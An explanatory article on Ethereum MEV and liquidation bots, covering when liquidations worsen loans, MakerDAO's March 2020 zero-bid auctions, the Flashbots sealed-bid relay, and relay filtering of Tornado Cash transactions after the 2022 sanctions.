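### When liquidation makes a loan worse

Repaying an amount r lowers the debt by r and the collateral by (1 + bonus) × r. This improves the loan only if the collateral exceeds the debt by a larger percentage than the bonus. In other words, the debt must be less than 1/(1 + bonus) of the collateral, which is 95.2% for a 5% bonus. The loan in the example passes that point when ether falls below $1,575:

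| Price of 1 ETH | Collateral | Debt ÷ collateral | Health factor | Effect of a liquidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200,000 | 75.0% | 1.067 | not allowed |
| $1,850 | $185,000 | 81.1% | 0.987 | improves the loan |
| $1,575 | $157,500 | 95.2% | 0.840 | no change |
| $1,540 | $154,000 | 97.4% | 0.821 | worsens the loan |

With ether at $1,540, the collateral is still worth $4,000 more than the debt. A bot repays $75,000 and takes $78,750, which leaves $75,250 of collateral against $75,000 of debt. The next bot repays $37,500 and takes $39,375, which leaves the collateral worth less than the debt. If bots continue until the collateral is gone, they will have taken $7,333 in bonuses. That is $3,333 more than the original $4,000 surplus, and the lenders lose the difference even though the price of ether hasn't moved since the first liquidation.

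*Toxic Liquidation Spirals* (Warmuz, Chaudhary and Pinna, 2022) derived this threshold after a loss on Aave. The trader Avraham Eisenberg had borrowed about $38 million of the token CRV against a deposit of USDC. On 22 November 2022 CRV rose by 75%, which increased the value of his debt. The bonus was 4.5%, so the threshold was 95.7%. Once the loan passed it, each liquidation made the loan worse, and Aave ended up with about $1.78 million of bad debt (debt with no collateral behind it).

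Bots therefore have to act early. In the example, the health factor reaches 1 when ether falls to $1,875, and bots can improve the loan only between that price and $1,575, which is 16% lower.

### MakerDAO on 12 March 2020

MakerDAO's borrowers lock collateral in a vault and receive newly created Dai, a token intended to stay at $1. Holders of another token, MKR, vote on the rules. In 2020 a vault holding ether needed collateral worth at least 150% of its debt. If the collateral's value fell below that, a bot could start an auction of it in lots of 50 ETH. Liquidators, which MakerDAO calls keepers, first bid increasing amounts of Dai. Once a bid covered the debt, they competed to accept less collateral for the same payment. The borrower got back whatever collateral remained.

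The auction works well for borrowers if keepers compete, but a sole bidder can win by offering almost nothing. Qin and colleagues found an average of 1.99 bidders per auction over the first two years.

Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* reports that ether fell 43% in a day, from $194 to $111, as the coronavirus pandemic hit financial markets. People rushed to move their money, and the average gas price rose more than sixfold to almost 80 gwei, with hourly averages near 200. ConsenSys' *How the Ethereum blockchain network performed during the global market shocks* concluded that the fee mechanism had worked because miners served the users who paid more. But keepers whose bots offered ordinary fees couldn't get their bids into a block in time.

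MakerDAO's oracle also had to send transactions through the congested network. At one point it reported $166 for ether when the market price was about $130. The delay gave some borrowers time to rescue their vaults. When the update arrived, the reported price dropped by more than 20% in one step, and many vaults became open to liquidation at once. Some borrowers had paid for services that would top up their vaults automatically, but the price had fallen past the level at which those services were supposed to act.

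MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) counts about 1,200 liquidated vaults and 4,447 auctions. About four keepers were active, with several bots between them:

- The Maker Foundation, which supported the protocol's development, ran one keeper. It had technical problems that the congestion made worse, and for several hours it struggled to place bids.
- A second keeper ran out of Dai and couldn't bid for several hours.
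- The two remaining keepers submitted numerous bids of almost zero.

Keepers easily ran out of Dai because they had to lock up the full amount of each bid for several blocks, as *StableSims* (2022) explains. A keeper that won an auction received ether and had to sell it for more Dai before bidding again. Borrowers were also buying Dai to repay their loans, and its price reached $1.126. *While Stability Lasts* (2020) calls this a deleveraging spiral, because each borrower who bought Dai made it more expensive for the next one to repay. A passage added to *(In)Stability for the Blockchain* (2019) after the crash suggests that the near-zero auctions may have made the spiral worse.

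A 50 ETH lot was worth about $6,500 at $130 per ether, and a keeper without competition could win it for a fraction of a Dai plus the gas fee. According to Glassnode, the winners took over $8 million in ether this way. Qin and colleagues estimated liquidators' total profit on MakerDAO that March at $13.13 million. Their estimate includes ordinary auctions and assumes the winners sold at the oracle's price.

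The auctions left MakerDAO about 5.4 million Dai short, or roughly 6.5% of the approximately 83 million Dai in existence on 1 April. The protocol's rules required it to cover the gap by creating and selling new MKR, which reduced existing holders' share of the total. By 29 March it had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai.

Borrowers also lost money, as those whose ether sold for zero got nothing back. After a normal liquidation, a borrower whose collateral had just fallen to 150% of the debt could hope to get back up to 37% of the debt's value, once the debt and a 13% penalty were repaid. Glassnode reports that the largest vault lost around 35,000 ETH, worth about $4 million.

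*Flash Crash for Cash* (2021) describes the events as a deliberate attack, in which someone filled the mempool with worthless, low-fee transactions to delay other bids. MakerDAO said there was too little evidence to confirm or rule out an attack. The attack explanation is not very convincing, because miners preferred transactions with higher fees, so low-fee ones shouldn't have delayed a keeper who paid the going rate. The panic alone could have caused the congestion.

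### The danger of stopping only some bots

The harm on 12 March came largely from bots that did not act. The zero bids were valid under the auction rules, and in normal conditions another keeper would have outbid them. MakerDAO reports that the missing keepers outbid later zero bids once they had found more Dai and dealt with the congestion.

Pausing bots may not make such a market safer. During the crash, a request to pause would most likely have reached operators who were easy to find and willing to cooperate, such as the Maker Foundation. If they had complied, the zero bidders would have had even less competition. Stopping every bot would have been less harmful in one respect, since nobody can win an auction without a bid. But the loans would have stayed open while their collateral lost value, and nobody was in a position to stop every bot.

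### What MakerDAO changed

MKR holders first voted to change the auctions. They raised the maximum lot from 50 to 500 ETH, so that keepers could sell the same collateral with fewer transactions, and they made the auctions longer. *Flash Crash for Cash* gives the new duration as six hours. MKR holders also accepted USDC as collateral, which let people create more Dai without depositing ether.

Longer auctions gave absent keepers time to return, but they also exposed bidders to price changes. Qin and colleagues found 641 MakerDAO auctions in which the winner lost money because the collateral's price moved during the auction.

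A later redesign, Liquidations 2.0, made liquidations faster. As *StableSims* describes it, the auction takes its starting price from the oracle, and the price then falls until a keeper accepts it. If the price falls too far, someone must restart the auction, which prevents the zero bids that were possible under the old design. Because a sale takes place in one transaction, a keeper can pay with a flash loan and doesn't need a stock of Dai.

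The new design removes two of the causes of the March 2020 failure, but keepers still have to get a transaction into a congested block, and the auction still depends on the oracle's price. *Vault as a credit instrument* (Zbandut and Goldstein, 2026) still lists liquidations that fail because of congestion among the main risks for depositors in lending protocols.

### Pausing the contract

If a lending protocol's administrator can pause liquidations, doing so stops liquidation bots much more effectively than asking their owners to stop them, because the pause applies to every bot that uses the contract. But it does not affect the price of the collateral.

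An administrator who pauses liquidations risks lenders' money if the price doesn't recover. Suppose the pause begins when ether falls to $1,850 in the earlier example. If ether then falls to $1,450, the 100 ETH of collateral is worth $145,000, which is $5,000 less than the debt. Had a bot liquidated half the loan at $1,850, the borrower would have 57.4 ETH left, worth about $83,300 at the new price, against $75,000 of debt, so the lenders would still be safe. If ether instead recovers to $2,000, the pause has saved the borrower a $3,750 liquidation bonus and a forced sale at a low price.

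On 12 March a pause would probably have helped MakerDAO. A vault that reached the 150% limit when the oracle reported $166 still had collateral worth about 100% of its debt at the day's low of $111, so keeping that collateral would have been far better than selling it for nothing. But nobody knew at the time that the price would stop at $111.

MakerDAO had an Emergency Shutdown, which closes the whole protocol and lets people claim the collateral. According to Glassnode, the community rejected it in favour of less drastic measures. A shutdown would have ended both the auctions and Dai's use as a working currency. A tool that froze only the liquidations would have fitted the problem better. In its account of 1 April, MakerDAO listed "liquidation freeze tools" among the subjects on which the Foundation would offer guidance.

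Many protocols have a timelock, a compulsory delay between a decision to change the rules and the change itself. The delay gives users time to withdraw if they dislike the change, but Zbandut and Goldstein point out that it also prevents operators from intervening during a crisis. An emergency pause that bypasses the timelock solves this, though users must then trust whoever controls it.

The best case for an automatic pause comes from Warmuz and colleagues, who propose stopping liquidations of a loan once further liquidations would make the loan worse. In their simulations of the Aave loss, the expected bad debt over the next 24 hours was about $500,000 with such a pause, and about $250,000 if the protocol instead reduced the bonus as the loan got worse, so that liquidations could continue without doing damage. Under the current rules, bad debt appeared in about 85% of the simulations and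 averaged $820,000 when it did. The alternatives reduced the probability to about 19%, but the average bad debt in those cases was $1.4 million.

So the proposals lower the expected loss but make the bad cases worse. The simulations used past prices of a single token, and two of the three authors listed addresses at 0VIX, another lending protocol. Their rule is also much narrower than a general pause, because it applies only to loans that liquidation would harm, and bots can still close the rest.

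### Smaller and slower liquidations

The bot in the first example repaid $75,000, although much less would have been enough. To bring the health factor back to exactly 1, it needed to repay

(150,000 − 0.80 × 185,000) / (1 − 0.80 × 1.05) = $12,500.

This would have cost the borrower a bonus of $625 instead of $3,750. Qin and colleagues call the excess over-liquidation and argue that limits of 50% or more favour bots over borrowers. They also show that a bot can get around the limit by liquidating twice. It first repays slightly less than $12,500, so the loan is still open to liquidation, and then repays half of what remains, for a total of almost $81,250. Allowing only one liquidation per loan in each block would make this much harder.

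Some evidence also favors slower liquidations. Qin and colleagues compared bots' profits with the amount of collateral on each protocol for Dai loans backed by ether only. MakerDAO's auctions consistently cost borrowers less than Compound's instant liquidations, except in March 2020. Lehar and Parlour's finding that the price recovers after isolated liquidations also suggests that spacing them out would reduce the damage.

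However, small liquidations leave the loan barely safe. After a $12,500 repayment, the slightest further fall in price would open it to liquidation again. A steady fall would require a long series of transactions, just when blocks are full and fees are high. Each small liquidation also earns the bot less. At a 5% bonus and a $100 fee, the bot loses money on any repayment under $2,000. In April 2021 Qin and colleagues found 350 loans on Compound that were open to liquidation but too small to be worth liquidating at that fee.

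Small liquidations can also backfire if selling the collateral moves the price. McFarlane (2025), in *Toxicity Bounds for Dynamic Liquidation Incentives*, adds this effect to the threshold of Warmuz and colleagues. Liquidation now makes a loan worse when

debt ÷ collateral > 1 / ((1 + bonus) × λ), where λ = 1 + 2c/y.

Here c is the value of the borrower's collateral and y is the amount of money in the pool where bots sell it. In the $1,850 example, c is $185,000 and pool A holds about $1.92 million of USDC, so the threshold falls from 95% to about 80%, and the loan is already at 81%.

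McFarlane's formula describes very small repayments, and larger ones can have the opposite effect. Repaying $5,000 would lower the health factor from 0.9867 to 0.9863, because the sale reduces the value of the borrower's other 97 ETH. Repaying $75,000 would raise it to about 1.05, because far less collateral is left to lose value. But the larger sale would push the price down by almost 8% for every other borrower. This example assumes that the oracle uses only pool A's price and that no arbitrage bot buys the ether back, so it exaggerates the effects on a large protocol.

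Sadeghi and Feinstein (2026), in *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees*, found that in their model several small liquidations earn the liquidator more than one large one when the exchange charges trading fees. This doesn't show that borrowers or lenders would benefit.

Whether slower liquidations help depends on why the price is falling. If the liquidations are the main cause, spreading them out gives buyers time to arrive, and fewer loans fail. If the cause is outside the market, waiting does little to stop the fall and leaves lenders with shrinking collateral. On 12 March ether was falling along with much of the world's financial markets, and MakerDAO's liquidations were at most a small part of the reason.

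## 2020–2022: bidding moves into private auctions

The bots that dropped out in March 2020 had trouble getting transactions through a crowded mempool. Pending transactions in the mempool were also public, and some bots made money purely by copying them. In *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*, Robinson and Konstantopoulos (2020) describe trying to return about $12,000 to its owner and losing it to such a bot.

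### A failed rescue

People who deposit tokens in a pool on the exchange Uniswap get other tokens as receipts. One user had accidentally sent such receipts to the pool's own contract, where anyone could call the "burn" function to redeem them and send the proceeds to any address. About eight hours later, Robinson, who worked at the investment firm Paradigm, realised that anyone could take the money. He expected bots to copy any transaction that tried to recover it.

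Robinson's team therefore hid the call inside a new contract. The contract stored the payment address, accepted calls only from the team's account, and did nothing until a separate transaction activated it. The team wanted the activation and the rescue to land in the same block, so that the rescue would fail if a bot simulated it in advance.

The company whose servers passed the team's transactions to Ethereum also saw that the rescue would fail, and rejected it. After several attempts, the team got careless and sent the rescue after the activation was already on the chain. Within seconds, someone else had called "burn" and taken the money. Robinson and Konstantopoulos never identified who took it, but a copying bot is by far the most likely explanation, because the money had sat untouched for eight hours before that.

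### What a copying bot can copy

*Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (Qin, Zhou and Gervais, 2021) presents a working algorithm for such a bot. Addresses appear in a transaction's data as fixed-length strings, so the bot can find the sender's address and replace it with its own. Making and testing a copy took 0.18 seconds on average.

They ran the algorithm on all 883 million Ethereum transactions from December 2018 to early August 2021. It could have profitably copied 188,365 of them, for a total of 57,037 ETH (about $35 million). Nearly three quarters of that ether came from three transactions that seem to have exploited a faulty contract, so a copying bot may profit most when it copies a theft. Flashbots (2021), in its report for March, mentions copying bots that took $3 million before hackers could and returned it.

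This simple algorithm would have failed against Robinson's contract, which checked the caller and didn't take the payment address from the transaction's data. The bot that beat him probably simulated the transaction, found the call to "burn" inside it, and copied only that call.

Robinson and Konstantopoulos didn't know any miners, but they advised anyone in their position who did to give the transaction directly to one. They also predicted that miners would soon start frontrunning users themselves.

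### Flashbots' sealed auction

In November 2020 Gosselin (2020), in *Flashbots*, announced an organisation of that name that would give everyone a private route to miners. Its leaders included Daian, and Paradigm supported it. In the original design, searchers sent their bids straight to miners and could stop dealing with any miner who stole from them. By the launch on 6 January 2021, Flashbots had added a relay, which it ran itself, to protect miners from spam. The auction worked like this:

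1. A searcher prepares a bundle, which is valid for one particular block.
2. The searcher sends the bundle to the relay, which forwards it to participating miners.
3. The miners run MEV-Geth, a modified version of the Ethereum program go-ethereum. It simulates the bundles and ranks them by how much they pay per unit of gas.
4. The miner puts the best bundle at the top of its block and fills the rest from the mempool. Losing bundles never reach the chain, so their owners pay nothing.

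A bundle can pay through ordinary gas fees, through a direct transfer to the miner, or both:

bid = (gas fees + direct transfer) ÷ gas used

A bundle that pays 0.20 ETH and uses 200,000 gas pays 1,000 gwei per unit of gas. It beats a bundle that pays 0.25 ETH and uses 400,000 gas, which pays only 625 gwei per unit.

Some searchers raised their bids by padding bundles with other people's transactions from the mempool. Flashbots changed the formula in April 2021 to prevent this and began discarding bundles that contained a failing transaction. From 24 May, miners could combine several bundles in one block.

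The main alternatives were public bidding and a private deal with a mining pool:

| | Public bidding | Flashbots' auction | Private deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees a bid before the block appears | Everyone | Flashbots and participating miners | The miner |
| Cost of losing | Fee for a failed transaction | Nothing | Depends on the deal |
| Who can bid | Anyone | Anyone the relay accepts | Whoever the miner chooses |
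| Who gets most of the profit | Usually the winning bot | Usually the miner | Depends on the deal |

The sealed auction favours miners because a bot can't see the bid it has to beat. In the Free Coin auction of 2018, the winner kept its bids about 0.2% above its rival's. In a sealed auction, it would have had to guess the rival's bid, and could have lost the whole trade by guessing too low.

Qin and colleagues apply a standard model of such auctions, in which each of n bots values the opportunity at a random amount between zero and some maximum. Each bot's best strategy is to bid (n − 1)/n of its own value, and the miner can expect (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the maximum, which is a third with two bots and 82% with ten. The model probably understates miners' share of simple arbitrage, where all competent bots calculate about the same profit and have to bid nearly all of it to win.

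Private auctions also give more owners a reason to enter their bots, because losing bids are free. In public auctions, some owners might have stayed away for fear of paying for failed transactions.

### Almost every miner joins

*A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (Weintraub, Torres and colleagues, 2022) estimated that miners with 61.7% of Ethereum's computing power were using Flashbots by March 2021. The share rose to 97.6% in May and later to about 99.9%. These figures count all of a miner's computing power if the miner produced even one block with a bundle that month. Flashbots' own estimate in early 2022 was 74.5%, which Weintraub and colleagues considered too low. The share of blocks that contained a bundle peaked at 60.6% in July 2021.

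Miners risked little by joining, because the new software was a small change from what they already used and they could ignore any bundle that didn't pay enough. They were also about to lose part of their income, because Ethereum would soon start destroying the base fee. Miners' total profit from bundles rose from about 1,000 ETH in March to about 10,000 ETH in April, according to Flashbots' report for April (2021).

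Searchers sent the relay more than 4 million bundles in March, and miners included 5,423, fewer than 1 in 700. Many of the submissions were probably repeats, since a bundle expires after one block. That many bids in the mempool would have burdened thousands of computers, but these all went to Flashbots. Its database became overloaded in mid-April, and for about three days Flashbots couldn't forward bundles quickly.

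### Fees and failed transactions

Gas prices fell steeply in early April 2021, and Weintraub and colleagues credit Flashbots with lowering them. They suggest that Flashbots split bidding into two auctions, so ordinary users no longer had to compete with bots. They compared gas prices with the number of sandwich attacks over time but did not control for other changes in demand. Flashbots had estimated before the launch that ending wasteful competition would free at least 2.4% of Ethereum's capacity, which seems too little to explain such a large drop by itself.

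There is better evidence that bots moved their bidding into private auctions. Flashbots reported fewer public transactions with fees above 2 ETH and more bundles that paid miners over 2 ETH. It also saw searchers shut down the bots that had competed in the mempool.

Qin and colleagues had expected a smaller effect. In their model, a bot keeps bidding in public as long as

(1 − α) × chance of winning × revenue > fee,

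where α is the share of computing power that uses the relay. Suppose a bot has a 50% chance of winning $610 and pays a $25 fee whether it wins or loses. Even with 90% of miners using the relay, its expected revenue is $30.50, so a public bid is still worthwhile. At 95% it would lose money on average.

They applied this test to about a million past arbitrages, picking each bot's chance of winning at random between 10% and 90%. With 90% of miners using the relay, 56% of the arbitrages would still have been worth broadcasting. But participation soon went well past 90%, and the model implies that public bids rarely pay at that level.

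Weintraub and colleagues later measured how many sandwiches bots still sent through the mempool. For several months their computer recorded every pending transaction it saw, about 126 million. They classed a transaction as private if it appeared in a block but not in those records. Of 99,928 sandwiches between November 2021 and March 2022, bots sent 81% through Flashbots, 13% through other private channels, and 5.6% through the mempool.

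Failed transactions became rare inside the auction but did not disappear. *How Special Relays Let Some Ethereum Transactions Skip the Public Queue* reports that about 1% of all Flashbots transactions failed after miners had included them. Bot owners paid nothing for losing bids, but they could still lose money on a bad trade that won. Weintraub and colleagues found 7,666 sandwiches that lost money, about 1.6% of those sent through Flashbots. They blame faulty contracts written by searchers.

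### Miners end up with most of the profit

Qin and colleagues estimated that bots made $540.5 million from December 2018 to early August 2021. They searched the blockchain for patterns, such as a single transaction that trades in a loop, or a pair of matching trades just before and after a user's trade. Arbitrage accounted for $277 million, sandwiches for $174 million and liquidations for $89 million. They covered only the main exchanges and lending protocols, and missed all CEX-DEX arbitrage.

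Most of this money probably came in 2021. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $28.8 million for the two years from December 2018. If the estimates are comparable, bots made about 95% of the total in the last eight months, but the earlier estimate may have covered fewer exchanges.

Weintraub and colleagues examined who kept the profit from about a million sandwiches between May 2020 and March 2022:

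| Average profit per sandwich | Without Flashbots | With Flashbots |
|---|---|---|
| Miner | 0.048 ETH | 0.125 ETH |
| Searcher | 0.13 ETH | 0.02 ETH |

On these averages, the miner's share rose from about 27% to 86%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Flashbots, because most of the sandwiches sent through it came later, when more bots were competing and searchers' profits might have fallen anyway. But Flashbots helped bring in the extra competitors, and its sealed auction gave them a reason to bid high. Weintraub and colleagues cite two other research teams that also found that miners earned most of the profit.

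One of Flashbots' stated goals was to distribute the benefits of MEV more widely, but in this period it did roughly the opposite, at least between searchers and miners.

### Who could use the relay

Flashbots promised a "permissionless" system, which it defined as one without a trusted intermediary that could censor transactions. The auction did not meet that definition from the day it opened, because Flashbots ran the only relay and could have dropped any bundle. Flashbots called the arrangement temporary and was working on a way to send encrypted bundles directly to miners.

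In practice, searchers could easily join Flashbots' auction. Flashbots initially issued access keys, but by April 2021 it had replaced them with signing keys, which it described as permissionless. Weintraub and colleagues, however, write that both searchers and miners had to apply through a website and pass a review. They had not tested whether Flashbots accepted everyone.

Miners faced stricter rules. In a 2021 draft called the Fair Market Principles, Flashbots said that its developers could remove a miner from the relay for any of these reasons:

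- running software that departed from the specification
- trading on the contents of bundles, or passing them to others
- favouring some searchers over others
- rewriting the chain to capture MEV

Under the draft, a miner could return after fixing the problem. Weintraub and colleagues describe a harsher rule, a permanent ban for any miner that altered a bundle. Under either rule, a private organisation could punish miners by cutting off a source of income. The threat probably worked fairly well against copying, since searchers already paid miners most of the profit and a miner would gain little more by stealing a bundle.

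Outsiders couldn't check whether Flashbots itself followed similar rules. Qin and colleagues point out that a dishonest relay could copy searchers' strategies, sell them, or outbid the highest bidder. They don't claim that Flashbots did any of this. Weintraub and colleagues tried to contact Flashbots to measure its pool of pending bundles, but couldn't reach it.

A searcher without access to the relay could still bid in the mempool. But miners placed bundles first and filled the rest of each block from the mempool, so a public bid usually came too late to win a contested trade. Other private channels included the Eden Network and direct arrangements with mining pools.

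### The argument over Flashbots

Flashbots argued that MEV would exist with or without its auction, and that the realistic alternative was "an insiders' game" of private deals. Some evidence supported this. Flashbots said traders had already approached mining pools with offers that bypassed any competition. Qin and colleagues found that 1.6% of transactions in the last full week of December 2020 had reached miners privately. In March 2021 one of the largest mining pools announced its own sandwich bots, but a trader quickly set a trap for them and took 130 ETH.

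The auction also made Robinson's kind of rescue much easier. Six volunteers used it to save more than $200,000 of other people's money in a few weeks. In October 2021 Flashbots opened the private route to ordinary users who wanted to avoid sandwich attacks. But a block that lost the race to join the chain still exposed the bundles inside it, and at least two bots watched for such blocks and exploited those bundles.

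Critics objected that Flashbots was helping bots take money from users. Weintraub and colleagues quote one group of researchers calling such services "theft" and the computer scientist Ed Felten calling them "a poorly designed tax on users." Bundles also made sandwiches safer for the bots. A searcher could bundle the user's trade with its own two trades, and miners had to include all three in order or none, which removed the risk of buying the tokens and then failing to sell them. Qin and colleagues also worried that giving miners more of the profit would strengthen miners' incentive to rewrite the chain.

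A reader commenting on the founding post, *Flashbots*, asked whether these were "open source dark pools". The description is fair in the sense that a dark pool is a private trading venue that hides orders from the public. But Flashbots published the bundles that miners had included, whereas Eden did not publish its private transactions. Weintraub and colleagues relied on the Flashbots data for much of their criticism.

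Flashbots had a good answer to the charge that it created private access to miners, since such access already existed, but a much weaker one for users whose trades were sandwiched. A fairer contest among bots does not help those users, and Weintraub and colleagues concluded that the auction increased the number of MEV transactions.

### An entrance with an operator

In 2019 bots submitted their bids in public auctions that nobody ran. By early 2022 four out of five sandwich attacks went through a Flashbots server. Flashbots could have switched it off without stopping ordinary transactions, which made it closer to a chokepoint than anything in the public auctions.

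Shutting down the Flashbots auction would not have stopped the bots. Most would probably have returned to the mempool or moved to another private channel, where their owners would again have had to pay for failed bids and worry about other bots copying their trades. A single bot that Flashbots banned would have lost many contested trades, but it could still have submitted transactions elsewhere and sometimes won.

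Miners could have done more damage by refusing all transactions from bots, however they arrived. Weintraub and colleagues report that two miners produced over 90% of the blocks containing bundles. But any miner that refused would have left the money to its competitors.

Flashbots could therefore hinder the bots but not keep them off Ethereum. Its power depended on how many blocks were open to transactions that had not passed through its relay. This mattered more after September 2022, when builders began paying validators through MEV-Boost to propose whole blocks and some relays filtered transactions to comply with sanctions.

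## 2022–2025: relays become a point of control

In September 2022, Ethereum replaced its miners with validators in the Merge, and MEV-Boost went into use at the same time. In the Flashbots auction of 2021, a miner received bundles and assembled the block itself. A validator that uses MEV-Boost receives a finished block through a relay. A month before the Merge, the US government had imposed sanctions on an Ethereum service, and several relays agreed to refuse blocks that involved it. This tested whether a few intermediaries could keep such transactions off the chain.

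### How a proposer buys a block

Öz, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?*, describe an auction that starts about twelve seconds before the block is due:

1. Builders send complete blocks to one or more relays, each with a bid for the proposer. They raise their bids as more valuable transactions arrive.
2. The relay checks that each block is valid and pays the proposer what the builder promised.
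3. The proposer's software requests the best bid from every relay it has registered with. It receives the amount and the block's header, a short summary with a fingerprint of the contents, but no transactions.
4. The proposer signs the header of the highest bid and sends the signature to the relay.
5. The relay checks the signature and publishes the full block.

The proposer has to sign before it sees the block's contents because it could otherwise copy the bots' trades and keep all the profit. The signature commits it to that block. *Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market* (Yang, Nayak and Zhang, 2024) explains that if the proposer signs a second block for the same slot, anyone can show the network both signatures, and the protocol penalises the proposer.

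But a proposer that signs blind can't check what it is buying. The relay solves this by seeing both the block and the signature, so both sides have to trust it:

| Step | Who has to trust whom | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A searcher sends a bundle | The searcher trusts the builder | The builder copies the trade or splits the bundle |
| A builder sends a block | The builder trusts the relay | The relay leaks the contents or ignores the bid |
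| The proposer signs | The proposer trusts the relay | The block pays too little, is invalid or never appears |
| The relay reveals the block | The builder and its searchers trust the relay's checks and the proposer | The proposer publishes a different block |

Relays can also misreport bids by accident. According to Öz and colleagues, some calculated a bid from the change in the proposer's balance, and so counted withdrawals of the proposer's own deposit as part of the builder's payment. If a builder pays 0.03 ETH in a block that also returns 0.02 ETH of the proposer's deposit, such a relay reports a bid of 0.05 ETH. This beats a genuine bid of 0.04 ETH, and the proposer loses 0.01 ETH without noticing.

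Some relays skip the validity check to save time. Ultra Sound, one of the largest, could forward bids without checking them because builders had left a deposit with it to cover bad blocks.

Anyone can run a relay, and Yang and colleagues counted ten in 2024. Proposers can register with several relays or none. By that year, about 90% of blocks came through MEV-Boost, mainly because proposers earn much less when they build their own blocks. *Expanding Mempool Perspectives*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, estimates that a proposer who builds its own block gives up about three times what it earns from transactions.

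### Sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a set of smart contracts that pool deposits of equal size so that outsiders can't easily match a withdrawal to a deposit. In August 2022, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned it. Nobody could change or switch off the contracts, so the sanctions had to work through the people and companies that handled the transactions.

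Flashbots complied, and its relay refused blocks with transactions involving listed addresses. Soon after the Merge, this relay had nearly 81% of the relay market, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum Is Not Under Attack*. That share excludes blocks that validators built themselves. If 90% of all blocks had come through MEV-Boost, Flashbots' relay would have handled about 73% of them, but MEV-Boost's share was probably lower early on.

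*SoK* (2022), a survey of defences against MEV, reports that three other relays also promised to filter: Blocknative, Eden and bloXroute's "Regulated" relay. bloXroute also ran a relay called Max Profit.

*Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) points out that proposers who wanted to comply with the sanctions could connect only to relays that promised to do so. But the leading relay changed, and by the winter of 2023–24 Ultra Sound, which wasn't one of the four relays that had promised to filter in 2022, was among the most dominant.

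### How long a filtered transaction waits

Suppose that a share f of blocks filters, and that each block filters or not independently of the others. A sanctioned transaction then has a chance of 1 − f of getting into any given block, and its mean wait is

1 ÷ (1 − f) blocks.

At 80% filtering this is five blocks, or one minute.

| Share of blocks that filter | Mean wait | Chance of still waiting after one minute |
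|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 block (12 seconds) | 0% |
| 50% | 2 blocks (24 seconds) | 3% |
| 80% | 5 blocks (1 minute) | 33% |
| 90% | 10 blocks (2 minutes) | 59% |
| 95% | 20 blocks (4 minutes) | 77% |
| 99% | 100 blocks (20 minutes) | 95% |
| 100% | forever | 100% |

Raising filtering from zero to 50% adds only twelve seconds to a transaction's wait, but raising it from 95% to 99% adds sixteen minutes. Even at 99%, someone who just wants to move money can do so before long.

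The actual delays were short. *SoK* found that sanctioned transactions waited a median of 14.93 seconds, compared with 8.87 seconds for others. If 80% of blocks had been filtered, half of the sanctioned transactions should still have been waiting after three blocks. A median of 15 seconds is consistent with a share closer to half. Many validators had probably not started using MEV-Boost, and the filters also had gaps. *SoK* concludes that the sanctions delayed these transactions but did not exclude them.

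Researchers have come to use the word "censorship" in this weaker sense. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) defines it as extra delay, on the grounds that no single party can delay a transaction for long when control rotates often among independent parties. Relays weaken that assumption somewhat. A different validator proposes each block, but if most validators use the same relay, one company decides what most of them may include.

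### Leaks and queues

Every relay let some sanctioned transactions through, including those whose operators had promised to block them. One reason was that blocklists were updated slowly. OFAC added addresses on 8 November 2022, and *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* found that Flashbots' relay updated its list only on 10 November. At 7,200 slots a day, the delay left thousands of blocks in which the relay was not checking for the new addresses. On other days the filters worked fairly well, and the relays that promised to filter delivered a much smaller share of blocks containing sanctioned transactions than the other relays did.

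The delay formula also treats filtering as random, so it leaves out the fees that any willing builder could still collect from transactions that filtering builders had rejected. *Expanding Mempool Perspectives* found that small builders let Tornado Cash transactions accumulate and then included them in batches, which helped them win auctions they would otherwise have lost.

Suppose a large builder that excludes sanctioned transactions bids 0.050 ETH, and a small builder can afford to bid only 0.045 ETH without including any. If each waiting Tornado Cash transaction tips 0.001 ETH, including six lets the small builder bid 0.051 ETH and win. The total tips in the queue grow the longer other builders refuse these transactions. How long a user waits therefore depends partly on how many other people use the same service and how much they tip. Poor users of a rarely used service would wait longest.

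Validators who built their own blocks also helped get Tornado Cash transactions included. Only one other group of block producers included more of them. These validators made up about 8–10% of the network and took whatever paid the highest tips, since few would bother to modify their software to filter. But according to the post, they were probably not essential, because the small builders would have included the transactions anyway.

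### The users who left

Tornado Cash lost most of its activity even though its transactions were still being included in blocks. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked deposits, withdrawals, balances and first-time users on Ethereum and two other chains from January 2020 to June 2025. Use fell steeply after the sanctions, and the pools for large deposits emptied first. The US government lifted the sanctions in March 2025, which removed the relays' legal reason for filtering Tornado Cash transactions, but activity had not recovered by June.

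Three months is a short time to judge a recovery, but filtering can't explain much of the decline. The sanctions deterred users much more effectively than the relays blocked transactions. People who use a mixer often leave their money in it for a while, because withdrawing at once makes the deposit easy to match, so an extra minute's delay would hardly bother them. They had more reason to fear that an exchange would freeze their account or that the government would prosecute them.

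Searcher bots would react differently to both kinds of pressure. A bot filtered out of 80% of blocks would lose about 80% of its trades, since its opportunities rarely outlast a block. But the filter worked from a list of addresses. Tornado Cash could not switch to new addresses because its deposits were held in contracts at fixed ones, and users had to go there to withdraw them. A bot's owner can move the money to a new account and contract for a few dollars in fees, and the relay would then have to identify the bot again.

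A relay that refused all sandwich bots would lose business, because builders could take their more valuable blocks to another relay on the proposer's list. The sanctions gave proposers a legal reason to accept a lower bid, but no comparable law required them to refuse blocks containing sandwich attacks.

### When relays fail

A proposer can produce a block without a relay, because its software builds one from the mempool if no usable bid arrives. Many proposers did this in November 2022 because of a flaw in the relays' checks. The relays passed on blocks that builders had submitted with a wrong timestamp and a wrong random value, and the proposers' software rejected them. Flashbots' *Post-mortem for a relay vulnerability* (2022) explains that an attacker could have used the flaw to keep every MEV-Boost block off the chain. No slots would have gone empty, because the proposers noticed the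 problem before signing anything.

So for a time a single attacker could have closed the private auction to every bot on Ethereum while ordinary users carried on. This is about as close as Ethereum came to letting one party stop the bots, but they could still have sent transactions to the mempool with high tips, as they did before 2021.

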